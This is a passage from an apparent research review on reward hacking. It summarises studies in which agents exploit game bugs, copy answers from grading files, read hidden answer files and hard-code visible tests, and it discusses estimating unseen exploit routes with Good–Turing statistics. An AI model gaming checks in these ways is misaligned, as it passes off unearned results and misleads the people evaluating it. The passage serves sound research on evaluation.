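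Pan and colleagues found one route outside the model. In the version of *Riverraid* with a shooting penalty, the agent flies a plane and earns reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they could survive without shooting. The table shows neither a fall in true reward nor an abrupt shift for this case, so an evaluator who looked only at the trend across network sizes would have missed the route.

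The outcomes also depend on how ability is measured. The *Riverraid* objective that puts too little weight on smooth movement appears harmless in the table, which uses network size as the measure of ability. When Pan and colleagues instead trained an agent for longer on that objective, the true reward rose and then fell.

Nobody wrote a list of strategies before these experiments, so we cannot say how many of the harmful behaviours were unlisted. A traffic engineer might well have thought of holding cars on a slip road, since some motorways use traffic lights to do this.

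### Availability and inclination

A criterion of richness is supposed to predict which routes are available, but experiments record which ones agents take. An agent may fail to find an available route, or find it and decide not to use it. An agent that finds an exploit in half its runs and uses it in 2 per cent of those has an exploit rate of 1 per cent. A second agent that finds the exploit in 1 per cent of its runs and uses it every time has the same rate, but only the second would become much more dangerous if it got better at searching.

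*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on tasks such as analysing logs and cleaning data. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked around the folder, found a file meant for the grading program and copied the answers from it in two steps.

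General ability doesn't explain these differences. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9 per cent, but o3's exploit rate was 11.8 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of only 0.6 per cent. Both models had the same exploits available, but R1-Zero's later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples.

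Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities for exploits. The exploit rate rose for every model, from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the last increase is too small to be significant by itself. An evaluator who had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on the easier tasks could have concluded that there was nothing to exploit.

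Changing what was available to the models also had a large effect. When Thaman protected the grading files, restricted access to other files and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. This supports the idea that an agent needs both control over a neglected part of its surroundings and a way to benefit from it. But Thaman's program sorts exploits into six fixed categories and, as Thaman acknowledges, may overlook new kinds, so the 0.8 per cent measures only how often the models still used exploits in those categories.

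In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the exploits themselves, so they knew that exploits were available. They put text-based games inside a simulated file system that contained, for example, a hidden file with the answer or game code with a deliberate bug. In their version of the word game *Wordle*, the bug made the game fill in the missing letters correctly when a player entered a word that was too short. Across the single-player games with a hidden answer, GPT-5.4 never read the answer file, while Grok 4.1 Fast read it in 56 per cent of its attempts.

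Most models exploited the games more often as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced the rate, but not to zero. When models played ten games of *Wordle* in a row with memory of the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the hidden file, but almost always used it again after the first time. This result separates finding a route from using it once found more clearly than most experiments do. But the method can't measure unlisted routes, because the software detects only exploits the researchers planted.

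*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in tiny grid worlds that other researchers had designed in 2017 to contain particular flaws. In one, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well for not avoiding a square that could switch it off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect, so even good behavior can be hard to interpret. In another, an agent earns reward for stepping on arrows that mark a circuit, and GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same arrow instead of completing laps. These domains are about as small and fully specified as any, so exploits don't require a large domain. But people had known about the flaws for years, and the prompts deliberately didn't explain the goal.

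*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict Pan and colleagues by finding that stronger models do *less* reward hacking. Coding agents worked on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The paper measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones.

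The measure covers both exploits and honest mistakes. One agent "wrote a compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of the visible tests and their answers, which is clearly an exploit. Other agents built features that worked separately but failed together, and many of these failures were probably honest mistakes. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes, so the gap could shrink even if the model used exploits just as often. The studies by Pan and by Zhao also differ in what greater ability can achieve. Pan's agents were trained to maximise the flawed reward, so greater ability made them better at that, whereas a stronger coding agent can also pass the tests by writing a program that works.

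Size did matter in the coding tasks, where the gap among the worst tenth of results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. This trend explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the number of ways that features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests. That is an argument from composition, but the agents' programs may often have failed in predictable ways.

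Exploit rates from ordinary use are unsuitable for testing the five criteria, because a domain with a low rate may have no unlisted routes or many that today's agents aren't inclined to use. A better test would be to ask agents openly to reach the goal by any means they can find, in a setting where this is safe, and to measure their inclination to use unlisted routes separately.

### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

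Suppose an evaluator has run an agent many times and wants to know how many kinds of route are still to come. There is a simple estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 and known as Good–Turing. If n runs succeed, and f₁ kinds of route appear in exactly one run each, the chance that the next successful run uses a new kind is about

f₁/n.

If 12 kinds appear exactly once in 200 successful runs, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

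This works because each of the 200 runs can be compared with the other 199. A run's route would have been new to someone who had seen the others only if none of them used the same kind. That is true of 12 runs, so the next run should have about a 12 in 200, or 6%, chance of using a new kind. The evaluator doesn't have to know how many kinds exist.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that tests other software by feeding it enormous numbers of varied inputs. *STADS* treats each path that an input takes through the software as a species in an ecological survey. In one trial, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours, and 447 paths appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

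A related formula estimates how many kinds are still unseen. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimate is about f₁²/(2f₂). After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, and the formula gave about 1,430 unseen paths. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate of about 6,370 was nearly 18 per cent too high. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to check such totals. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from situations a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to be reliable.

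With only 200 runs, the 6 per cent figure is also quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent runs. With probability at least 1 − γ, the true chance of a new kind differs from the estimate by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 200 runs and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 0.36, so under this guarantee the true chance could be as high as 42 per cent. The actual error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most four percentage points would take about 16,000 runs.

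This estimate depends on the level of description as much as a list does. If the evaluator records every exact sequence of actions as a separate kind, all 200 runs may be unique, and the estimate is 100 per cent. If the only kind is "succeeds somehow", the estimate is zero. In a milder case from *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a computer sorted samples by their wording, so it counted paraphrases of the same idea as different and overestimated novelty.

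The runs must also be independent samples from an agent that doesn't change. Many fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, which can make a forecast inaccurate. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's trials, the fuzzer had reached 70.5 per cent of the statements in a program. A forecast based on similar statistics predicted 71.7 per cent after another five minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3 per cent.

Replacing the agent with a stronger one causes a worse problem. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme restricts the estimate to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. Good–Turing estimates the probability that the agent used for the sample will next take a route of a kind that hasn't appeared. The evaluator wants the probability that the stronger agent will take a route of one of those kinds, but the sample contains no information about how likely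 that agent is to take each kind of route.

An additional assumption could connect the two. If the stronger agent were at most three times as likely as the weaker one to take any particular kind of route, its chance of a new kind would be at most 18 per cent (three times 6 per cent), ignoring the error in the 6 per cent. But no multiple is large enough for a route that the weaker agent can't carry out, because p_i is then zero. Böhme gives the example of a fault in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't imitate a low battery will never find the fault, but its estimate will still fall towards zero as it runs.

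A sample of the weaker *NetHack* agents' runs would likewise not have included the hallucinogenic mould trick that a later agent used. Extrapolating from weaker agents would also have failed for Pan's traffic agents, because the smaller ones all merged and the larger ones stopped on the slip road.

The estimate could still be useful as a baseline. An evaluator could sample a weaker agent, calculate the chance that its next route would be new, and then run a stronger agent in the same domain. If that chance is 6 per cent and 30 per cent of the stronger agent's routes are new, most of the new routes come from the difference in ability rather than from too little sampling. Nobody seems to have made this comparison across domains that differ on the five criteria.
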